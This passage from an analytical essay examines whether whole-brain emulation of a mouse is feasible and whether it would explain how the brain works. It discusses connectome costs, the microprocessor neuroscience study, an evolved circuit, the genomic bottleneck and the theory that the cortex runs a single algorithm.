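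Wang and colleagues (2025) built a successful model of the mouse visual cortex without using data on its wiring. They trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons while mice watched films. One part estimates what reaches the mouse's retina, given where its eye is pointing, and another accounts for its running speed. A core processes this information, and a final part uses the result to predict each neuron's activity. The core learned from eight mice, and the model predicted activity more accurately than networks trained separately on each animal.

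Wang's model predicts how neurons will respond to films it hasn't seen, which makes it useful for planning experiments. But it doesn't copy the neurons' connections, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation, and only weak evidence for premise 1.

Schons thinks recording every neuron in a mouse's brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever, so modellers can't count on it. They will have to work out how most neurons behave from their shapes, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably even in the worm.

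### The right number of neurons

Modellers can build large simulations without a connectome if they estimate the wiring from averages. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues simulated a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections until the neurons fired much as they do in living mice. The model led to several predictions about the cortex's wiring, and independent experiments confirmed some of them. But Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) had to change the strengths of the model's connections and add feedback before it matched measurements of electric currents in the cortex.

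A model can match one set of recordings and still be wrong, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. The Blue Brain Project had this problem on a larger scale. Its largest recent model contains 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and 14.2 billion synapses. The software placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, then removed many of them to match the densities seen in real tissue.

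In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. Schons explains that the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation also gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

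Such a simulation shows that computers can handle a network of that size. It also shows engineers what to improve, since the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from other chips. Neuroscientists can use simulations with average wiring to study questions that don't depend on exact connections, such as which mix of excitatory and inhibitory neurons keeps activity stable.

A simulation can have the right number of neurons without being a copy of any particular brain. A mouse's memory of a maze depends on the strengths of particular synapses, which can't be recovered from averages. Its innate fear of foxes presumably depends on specific connections too. A simulation with the wrong connections could have realistic firing rates and still be unable to find food.

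Exact wiring would matter less if the simulation could learn. Engineers might then start with a rough copy of a newborn mouse's brain and let it acquire the rest through experience, as a pup does. They would need to know the brain's rules of plasticity.

### Brains that can't learn

Most of these models keep their connections fixed while they run, so they can't learn anything new.

Plasticity works on several timescales. A synapse can strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second because it has just been active. Longer-lasting changes take minutes or hours, and over days neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. According to one well-known rule, a synapse becomes stronger if the first neuron fires just before the second, and weaker if it fires just after. Neuroscientists have tested rules like this mostly by stimulating cells in regular patterns in the laboratory. In a living mouse,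 thousands of signals arrive irregularly, and sleep, stress and hormones affect what the animal remembers.

These rules are difficult to measure in a whole brain because a connectome records only one moment. Researchers can watch only a small fraction of the synapses in a living animal. They could compare the brains of trained and untrained mice, but they would need many brains because wiring differs between individuals regardless of training. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this too expensive even for small volumes of tissue. They also found no substantial plasticity dataset for zebrafish.

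This gap matters a great deal because engineers would need the learning algorithm to train an enlarged mouse brain to human level. An emulation with fixed connections might help them look for it. They could test candidate rules in the emulation to see which let the emulated mouse learn a maze as quickly as a living mouse, and with the same mistakes. But several rules might pass that test, just as several sets of connections can produce the same activity.

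### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain to map its connectome would cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

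He bases this on three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can show synapses. They can label neurons with different combinations of proteins, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. And Google's PATHFINDER program reduces human checking about 80-fold.

The lower estimate assumes that methods tested on tiny samples will work on a whole brain. E11 Bio, the non-profit that developed the protein labels, demonstrated them on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The whole brain is roughly 45,000 times larger. Schons also puts the current cost of checking at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. A budget of $100 million allows about $1.40 per neuron for everything, including the imaging.

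A connectome is only part of an emulation. Schons suggests that the first convincing emulation of a mouse could come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion. He assumes that researchers will first succeed with an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, which he thinks could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. He adds that the mouse could easily cost $10 billion and take until the 2040s.

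In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and said human emulation was probably a few decades away. It didn't give a date for the mouse. Its figures come from work that Schons did with one of its researchers, so they are not an independent check on his.

More money could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. AI already does much of the neuron tracing, but Schons doubts it will speed up the whole process as much. Technicians still have to preserve, slice and stain tissue, and many steps can't begin until others have finished.

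The date also depends on what people would accept as a convincing copy of a mouse. A copy that could see, walk and find food in a familiar cage might need only fixed connections, but to learn its way around a new cage it would also need the rules by which connections change. We can't predict from the falling price of connectomes when scientists will have those rules.

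## Whether a working copy of a brain would explain it

Nobody has an emulated mouse, so we can't check directly whether experiments on one would show how its brain works (premise 2). But researchers have tried to explain a computer chip, an artificially evolved circuit and various artificial neural networks, all systems in which they can see every part and repeat every experiment. Their results give some idea of how much complete access helps.

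### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were an animal. This chip ran the Apple I computer, and an almost identical one ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny electronic switches). Every transistor follows the same known rule, so this wiring map, or connectome, was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

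Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small temporary stores). Then it fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

They removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study animals with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. A transistor that mattered only to Donkey Kong might belong to a circuit that adds numbers, which the game happened to need while starting up, but a neuroscientist might mistake it for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

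Neuroscientists also look for neurons that respond to a particular feature of the world, such as a line at a certain angle. Some of the chip's transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness. None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to brightness. They probably just switched on more often at some stages of the game than at others.

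Other methods gave results very like those from brains. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, yet large groups switched together far more than independent parts would. Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors revealed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. Software that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

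Some findings were correct but didn't help much, because an engineer could know them all and still have no idea how the chip adds. One statistical method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, a store used in calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one showed when the chip switched between reading and writing memory.

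When a draft of the paper appeared in 2016, critics said a chip was a poor stand-in for a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip responds the same way every time, while a brain's responses vary. Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Sejnowski sees no reason to expect that methods suited to one will suit the other.

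Most of these differences make a brain harder to explain than a chip, so they don't support premise 2. For instance, removing a part may seem to have no effect if a spare circuit takes over. Sejnowski could still be right that the methods work better on brains than on chips. Neurons in the same area often do related jobs, so a neuron's responses may reveal more than a transistor's. But Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely sided with Jonas and Kording, agreeing that current methods might never show how the brain computes.

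A better objection is that Jonas and Kording made little use of the access they had. They applied each method in its standard form, to a chip that was only starting up games. They acknowledge that if the chip had repeated a single sum, removing transistors might have revealed more about what each one does. They also think a researcher might find the adding circuit by looking for it, if she understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one part of the chip. Researchers with an emulated mouse could similarly cut out a patch of cortex and feed it whatever signals they liked. But nobody knows what the cortex's equivalent of an adding circuit is, so they wouldn't know what to look for.

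Jonas and Kording expect that once someone has guessed the right structure, testing it would be reasonably easy. Complete access helps researchers reject wrong guesses quickly, but they still have to think of the right one. They may eventually find it by guessing and testing if the brain is simple, but they may never find it if the brain isn't. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on premise 3.

### A circuit without a designer

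Engineers divide a chip into parts and limit how the parts affect each other so that they can follow their own designs. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let artificial evolution configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip without these restrictions. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one, and a signal took only a few billionths of a second to pass through a cell.

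Thompson began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation mainly from the best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. He then held the outputs of various cells constant and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100.

Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, so anyone who relied on the wiring diagram would have dismissed them as irrelevant. Holding one of them constant, in a corner of the circuit, caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Holding another constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

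Engineers who later analysed the circuit could detect no activity in it during a pulse, yet within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse ending, its output correctly showed whether the pulse had been long or short. They simulated the wiring on a computer and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither copy worked. Their best guess was that a tiny electrical charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip during the pulse.

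They did explain much of the rest. They worked out how the circuit turned this small difference into a steady output, and found that the apparently unconnected cells lay along the paths of important signals and affected their timing. So even a very tangled circuit can be partly understood.

Brain modellers could run into the same problem as these engineers, whose copies lacked a physical property that nobody knew to include. But if an emulated mouse behaved like a mouse, its makers would know they had included everything necessary for that behaviour. They could then remove details one at a time, such as the slower chemical signals, to find out which mattered. Neuroscientists can't do this nearly as cleanly with a living brain.

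The circuit's job is also much simpler than its workings. Given a clock, a programmer could write a tone detector in a few minutes. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes makes a similar point about the thirty or so neurons that produce rhythms in a crustacean's stomach. Neuroscientists have studied them for decades without fully explaining how they work, but he could write one line of code that produces a rhythm. He thinks people can work out what any useful brain circuit is for, then write a program that does the same thing. He is most confident about the cortex and much less confident about the areas that control instincts.

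Byrnes's examples are easy because researchers already know that the crustacean's neurons produce a rhythm. With a patch of cortex, they would first have to find out what its function is.

### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks are more like brains than the chip is, because they learn and nobody chooses their individual connections. Yet developers can read every weight (the number that sets a connection's strength), record all of a network's activity, repeat any run exactly and delete any part of the network. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) therefore proposes testing neuroscientists' methods on them. If the methods reveal no simple explanation even in these networks, neuroscientists should take that seriously as a finding.

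Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI systems, has had some clear successes. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the pattern was a real step in the model's reasoning.

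But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model did, and it could take a person hours to analyse a prompt a few dozen words long. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar assessment in *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, a page on the website for their book about superhuman AI. They note that researchers have worked out how a small network adds, and why AIs sometimes answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 (they treat the numbers as dates). But nobody knows exactly why a language model makes the chess moves it does.

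A success rate of a quarter is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it seems. Researchers who study language models mainly try to explain what the models have learned. As with Byrnes's ConvNet, programmers already know the learning algorithm and can train another model without that explanation. Likewise, engineers who knew a mouse's learning algorithm could use it without understanding the mouse's memories.

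The comparison is incomplete because a mouse's learning algorithm is also unknown. In a closer test, researchers would study a network during training, without seeing the training program, and try to work out the rule for changing its weights. They might well succeed, since they could see every weight before and after each example. Working out the rule would be harder in an emulated mouse, especially if its brain used different rules for different kinds of synapse.

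### An explanation may exist and still be hard to find

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty of explaining today's AI doesn't show that intelligence has no explanation. People have often wrongly decided that something was beyond science. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a vital principle, something in living things beyond ordinary physical and chemical forces.

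They also argue, much as Byrnes does, that intelligence must have regularities because one brain design produced both handaxes and nuclear reactors, whereas bees can build hives but not dams.

Yudkowsky and Soares think much of what remains to be discovered lies at levels of explanation between single neurons and everyday remarks such as "Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice." Some people with amnesia tell a nurse the same joke, word for word, several times. This suggests that the brain repeats a stable calculation, which someone could in principle describe without tracking every neuron. Computer scientists already understand some parts of intelligence. For example, they have precise ways to measure how simple a hypothesis is. They also understand all of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because people wrote its code by hand.

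A particular AI might still be mysterious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a burning log. Nobody can predict exactly where its first ember will fly, but people know what fire is and can use it.

These are good reasons to think that intelligence can be explained, but they don't show that people could find the explanation by taking a brain apart. The programmers of Deep Blue understood it because they had built it, and according to Braitenberg's rule, building a machine is easier than working out how an existing one works. The argument about handaxes, like Byrnes's version, concerns only human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves believe that humanity is nowhere near a mature science of intelligence.

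### What an emulation would add to a living brain

Neuroscientists with an emulated mouse could record every neuron. They could also replay a moment with the same random noise and change one thing, so that any difference came from that change. If they removed a type of cell, they could turn off plasticity to stop the rest of the brain from adapting to the loss.

Researchers could also replace parts of an emulation. By one standard that Jonas and Kording discuss, someone understands a region of the brain when she can describe its inputs and outputs accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part. Surgeons can rarely do that in a living animal. In an emulation, a researcher who suspected that a circuit only kept time could replace it with a few lines of code. If the emulated mouse still behaved normally, she would have good evidence that she was right, and one fewer part of the model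 left to explain.

But Jonas and Kording could record, repeat and remove whatever they liked in their chip, and they still failed to explain it by standard methods. Researchers also couldn't afford to try everything. On the earlier assumptions about price, an emulated mouse running at five times real speed would cost about $33 an hour. A test that lasted an hour for the mouse would take 12 minutes and cost about $6.50. Removing each of 70 million neurons in turn would therefore cost:

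70,000,000 × $6.50 ≈ $450 million

A rich laboratory might pay that. However, many functions probably depend on several neurons that can replace each other, and removing every pair would cost about 35 million times as much. Researchers would have to choose their experiments, and they can only choose well with some idea of how the brain might work.

An emulation would also give limited help in finding the learning algorithm. Its makers could test candidate rules in it, but most of the evidence for those rules would have to come from living animals. An emulation could help explain how small changes in separate synapses add up to knowing the way through a maze, because researchers could change a rule slightly and see what the emulated mouse could no longer learn.

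### Whether understanding has to come first

All these experiments assume that scientists could build an emulation first and explain it afterwards. Hanson thinks they could if they had a model of each type of cell. He told Scientific American that the necessary technology would probably be ready within about a century.

He defends this view in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a reply to the writer Tim Lee. Lee argues that one computer can emulate another only because the designers specified which details matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers would have to guess what to leave out. Lee expects their small errors to accumulate, as they do in weather forecasts.

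Hanson answers that the brain, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals. A system that processes signals has to isolate them from most of what is happening inside it, or irrelevant changes would spoil the results. A modeller therefore needs to reproduce only the relatively few properties that carry signals. Hanson points out that people can still do most of their work on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with their neurotransmitters. He thinks an emulation could be about that inexact and still do most people's work.

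Thompson's circuit looks like a counterexample, because it processed signals using connections that no engineer had intended. But it evolved in one corner of one chip, within a 10°C range. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that they couldn't depend on any one chip's peculiarities.

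Natural selection works somewhat like this, since the same genes have to produce working brains in many slightly different animals. Brains therefore probably rely less on such accidents than Thompson's circuit did. Still, neuropeptides in the worm carry signals between neurons that don't touch, so a modeller can't assume that all the important signals travel along the wiring.

Byrnes thinks there are many more surprises of this kind and gives several in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), where "uploading" means emulating a particular person's brain. One concerns the neurons that make a mother's milk flow. While her young suckle, these neurons release the hormone oxytocin together in a pulse every few minutes, although no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers took decades to build a model of these cells that reproduced the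 pulses, even though they knew what they were trying to explain and the cells were unusually easy to study. In that model, the neurons release chemicals from the branches that normally receive signals.

Some signals also last far longer than a typical laboratory test of a neuron. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it. New tastes set off chemical changes in certain cortical neurons within about half an hour, and some of these changes take eight hours to fade. A modeller who assumed that neurons respond only to the previous few seconds would struggle to make sense of the data. Other neurons have receptors that start long chains of chemical reactions, which may alter how their synapses learn.

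Byrnes argues that modellers who don't understand the brain can't tell which of these details matter. Suppose an emulated mouse keeps forgetting where it found food. Its makers may have left out hundreds of processes, any of which could be responsible. If they know how the relevant circuit stores memories, they can work out what is missing and either measure it or write a substitute.

This seems right for processes that interact over hours, which any realistic model of learning would have to include. It is less convincing for simple reflexes. The fly model that predicted feeding from wiring and one adjustable number shows that modellers can copy some circuits without first understanding them in detail. Byrnes also has in mind a copy of a particular person, and a simulated mouse that only had to find food in a familiar cage might need much less accuracy.

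A commenter on his essay proposes avoiding the detailed neuroscience. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record real mice, and train a neural network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real ones. This might eventually work, but like the network trained on recordings of worms, the result would not be an emulation. Anyone trying to explain it would face much the same problem as people who study language models today.

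Byrnes and Hanson agree that scientists should start by mapping the connectome, but they expect very different results. Byrnes imagines the code for an emulation built Hanson's way as an enormous list of numbered neurons, with the properties and connections of each. Code built Byrnes's way would look more like an unusually complicated AI program, with readable learning algorithms and sensible names for quantities such as prediction errors. Only the person's memories and habits, taken from the scan, would be an unreadable mass of numbers.

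*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning a brain and making the scan function as largely independent problems. Byrnes thinks they are closely linked. He expects that scientists will not realise their scan lacks essential data until they understand how the brain works, and that they will then have to go back and measure what is missing.

If Hanson is right, we could have a working copy of a mouse brain that nobody can explain. Premise 2 would then matter a lot, and the experience with the chip suggests that researchers might be stuck for a long time unless they had good theories to test. If Byrnes is right, premise 2 is hardly needed, because scientists would have to discover the brain's principles before they could build the emulation. They could then use the emulation to confirm those principles.

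Byrnes finds this worrying, because people who understood an emulation could also change it, for example by giving it ten times as much cortex. He would prefer a copy of one intelligent, kind person that nobody understood well enough to easily turn into anything else. He thinks that if the principles became public, brain-like AGI that copied nobody would follow the first human emulations within a couple of years at most. In a comment on his earlier essay, he says he expects human-level AGI to come before any emulation of a human mind. The first emulated mouse would then show only that the principles behind it had been discovered by that date, and AI companies might already have been using them for years.

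## How simple the brain's design is

According to premise 3, experiments on a copied brain would uncover a few general principles rather than thousands of special tricks. Nobody can run those experiments yet, but there is other evidence about how simple the brain's design is. A genome can hold only a limited amount of design information, and the mammalian cortex looks surprisingly similar from one area to the next.

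### More wiring than the genes can list

DNA uses four chemical letters, so each letter holds two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters:

3,100,000,000 × 2 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

A human brain may have about 170 trillion synapses. If it takes 100 bits to record which neurons a synapse joins, where it sits and how strong it is, the total is:

170,000,000,000,000 × 100 bits ≈ 2 petabytes

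That is about 2.7 million times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to hold instructions for the rest of the body. The genes therefore can't list most of the wiring.

The figure of 100 bits is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) counts only the information needed to identify the neuron at the far end of each connection. At 37 bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections, the total is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity (Zador gives a factor of a million). A mouse has far fewer connections, but *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a simple list of them would fill roughly 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times the size of its genome.

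Only very small animals have genomes large enough to list every connection in their brains. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, roughly 2,000 times the 90,000 or so needed for a table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons. But the wiring varies from worm to worm, so having room for a complete list doesn't mean that the genome contains one.

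Salamon and colleagues use the Manhattan phone book as an example of something with no underlying simplicity, since no simple edit to its first half would produce the names and numbers in the second. The inherited design of a mammal's brain can't list every synapse separately in this way, so most of the wiring must come from rules that apply to many neurons at once, from experience, or from chance.

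### Whether a small genome means a simple brain

Kurzweil drew a bolder conclusion, quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". He estimated that compression would shrink the genome to about 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. His arithmetic is roughly right, because 2 petabytes is about 80 million times 25 million bytes. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a repost of an attack by the biologist PZ Myers, reports that Kurzweil equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

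Some neuroscientists make a similar argument. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for the idea that a program can't produce anything more complex than the program and its data together. On this view, complete connectomes should be hugely redundant, and researchers would do better to look for the principles by which a brain wires itself.

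Myers objected that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools and conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain takes shape as those cells interact. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed working out the brain from its genes and had only used the genome to estimate how complex the design was. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both men agree nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from the genome.

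Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, then attacked the estimate itself. He argued that if a process starts with a little information and adds more as it goes along, the starting amount doesn't limit how complex the result can be. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and announces how little information it takes to make Microsoft Word.

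The comparison is a good one, but the information in Word came from programmers, who were outside the chip. Myers needs to show that an outside source likewise gives a developing brain more design than its genes contain. The laws of physics and chemistry help shape the brain, but they are the same for every species. The egg supplies a working cell. Chance supplies a lot of detail, and *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) describes the brain's architecture as partly a product of random development. But people with different accidents in their wiring can all think, so the particular accidents can't be what makes thinking possible. Experience probably supplies even more than chance does, and an AI can have experience too.

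Myers also says that each pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that a brain made of identical ones wouldn't work. He is probably right. Anyone copying Kurzweil's own brain would have to reproduce those differences, but someone building an AI would only need a process that creates useful ones. Training already does this for artificial networks, which start with random connections and become more specialised.

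*Lost in translation* starts from the same gap between genome and brain, and argues that much of the brain's functional architecture must vary from person to person because genes can't specify it identically in everyone. This conclusion looks opposite to Kurzweil's, but it is compatible with his argument if the shared design is small and most of the remaining complexity is specific to each person.

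The calculation therefore limits how much design people can inherit through their genes. But the limit is high, since 775 megabytes of plain text would fill about 1,500 long books. Even Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would give each of 4,000 specialised mechanisms more than 6,000 bytes. The genome has room for a mind like a Swiss army knife, with many specialised tools, so the calculation can't establish premise 3.

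A short description may also be impossible to understand. Thompson's tone detector had only 100 cells, and engineers never fully explained it. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) give a reason to expect genomes to be similarly hard to understand. They reject the popular comparison to a blueprint, because each part of a blueprint corresponds to one part of the building, and a blueprint doesn't explain how to construct it. They compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses can draw new horses, but no single number in its middle layer has to represent a leg or a mane.

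On this account, most traits depend on many genes at once, and no section of DNA describes how a patch of cortex works. Unlike an autoencoder, an embryo also has to build its own decoder as it grows. Mitchell and Cheney offer the comparison as an analogy, and they list the genome's "data format" among the open questions. If the analogy is sound, the brain's inherited design could be compact but about as hard to read as the weights of a neural network.

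### Rules for wiring

Zador calls the gap between genome and brain a "genomic bottleneck". In his view, evolution can pass on only what fits through it, so it passes on rules for wiring. A very short rule can cover a huge number of neurons. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

He thinks these rules do more than set up a general learner, and argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection should favour such abilities, because an animal that is nearly competent at birth is more likely to survive its first month than one that has to spend the month learning. Learning is useful when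 the world changes too fast for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

The bottleneck therefore has mixed implications for premise 3. It favours general rules over separate instructions for each connection. But if Zador is right about behaviour, much of a mouse's competence comes from inherited know-how specific to living as a mouse, and engineers who extracted only its learning algorithm would not capture that know-how.

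Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether innate ability could pass through a bottleneck. They used an artificial network with 636,010 parameters that learns to recognise handwritten digits, and gave each neuron a ten-digit binary label to represent the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons as input and calculated how strongly they should connect. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the genomic network to approximate its connections, rebuilt the large network from the genomic one, and repeated this cycle 500 times.

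A genomic network with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, could produce a large network that recognised 94% of digits correctly before any further training. Guessing would give 10%, and full training gives about 98%. At 1,038-fold compression, the large network still got 79% right before further training.

The compressed networks started better but didn't learn any faster, and rules extracted from digits didn't help with recognising clothes. Rules extracted from a harder task, sorting colour photographs of cats, aeroplanes and the like, did help a network learn to read house numbers. They helped as much as copying the whole trained network, which had 92 times as many parameters. In a simulation of a running animal, uncompressed networks often made the animal tumble or glide along on its back instead of running, whereas compressed ones made it run normally. So a bottleneck can favour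 general solutions, at least when the task is rich enough to have them.

These experiments show that a small set of numbers can encode a useful ability, but a brain would need far more compression than 322-fold. The method also fed what each large network had learned back into its "genes", which animals can't do. The successful rules were 1,973 numbers in another neural network, rather than principles a scientist could write on a blackboard.

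A simpler way to save information is to repeat the same module. Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that identical modules alone could hold specialised knowledge, such as how to build a web. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit in networks that had to remember up to 40 binary digits and report whether the number of ones was odd or even. Every module could have the same internal wiring, but earlier work had shown that the links between modules couldn't simply be duplicated too. A small genomic network generated suitable links, with far fewer parameters to train when the modules were large. A brain made of repeated modules might also need varied connections between them, though the rules for making those connections could still be compact.

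### One circuit across the whole cortex

The most important candidate for a repeated module is in the cortex. In the 1970s Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex has the same basic circuit. If he is right, one area processes sight and another processes sound because they receive different signals.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, popularized the idea in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). He argued that the areas of the cortex all use variations on a single learning algorithm. If he is right, premise 3 is much more plausible, because scientists who understood one patch of cortex would understand most of the others.

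Jacob Cannell extends the idea to the whole brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He proposes that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that people inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. He also argues that evolution favors simple designs, because extra genetic information takes energy every time a cell copies it and short solutions are much easier to find by chance. The main visual area of the human cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason why it should need a more complicated design than a smaller area, since genes could repeat the same pattern more often.

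The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on newborn ferrets, reported by Sharma and colleagues in 2000. They redirected nerve fibres so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, which then developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could also see using the auditory cortex, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests that the crude surgery might explain the difference.

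Innate differences between the two areas might also account for it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The auditory and visual cortex are fairly similar to begin with. Both process signals from an orderly sheet of sensors, in the inner ear or the retina, and neither is mainly responsible for planning or language. Sharma's team showed that input has a large effect on what a sensory area becomes, but they didn't show that any patch of cortex could do any job.

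People provide similar evidence. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision. These areas are flexible enough to use a different sense, but they are still used to locate things.

Cannell also notes that many different learning algorithms develop edge detectors like the brain's when trained on suitable images. He calls this a computational proof that the cortex has one learning algorithm. The result seems less helpful than that, because if many algorithms produce the same detectors, finding them in two areas of the cortex doesn't show that the areas use the same algorithm, let alone which one.

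### How much the areas differ

Anatomists can tell cortical areas apart under a microscope. Some have three layers, most have six, and the visual cortex of primates has more. Areas also differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their cells, and the wiring within and between them.

Byrnes thinks these differences resemble different settings of one algorithm (*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026). His best argument is that the cortex contains fairly smooth gradations between three-layer and six-layer areas. A programmer could gradually turn one version of a neural network into another while keeping it useful at every step, for example by shrinking some of its layers until they disappeared. That wouldn't work for turning a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles.

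This is good evidence that the areas are related. The differences could still be important, because a change of settings can determine whether an artificial network learns anything at all. Small adjustments may also have large effects in brains. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes simulations by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probability that one type of neuron would connect to another nearby. Their networks acquired some innate abilities, including control of movement. Evolution could have specialised cortical areas in the same way, without producing a new circuit for each.

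The number of cell types looks like a more serious problem. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the mouse brain that sort its cells into thousands of types, mainly by which genes each cell has switched on. If each type does something different, a complete explanation of the mouse brain will be very long.

But cells that use different genes don't necessarily compute different things. The types also aren't spread evenly. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, one of the atlas teams, which included Fei Chen, found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex and control functions such as hunger, sleep, fear and mating. The cortex, where most people expect to find the principles of general intelligence, has fewer types than its size would suggest.

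### Learning circuits and steering circuits

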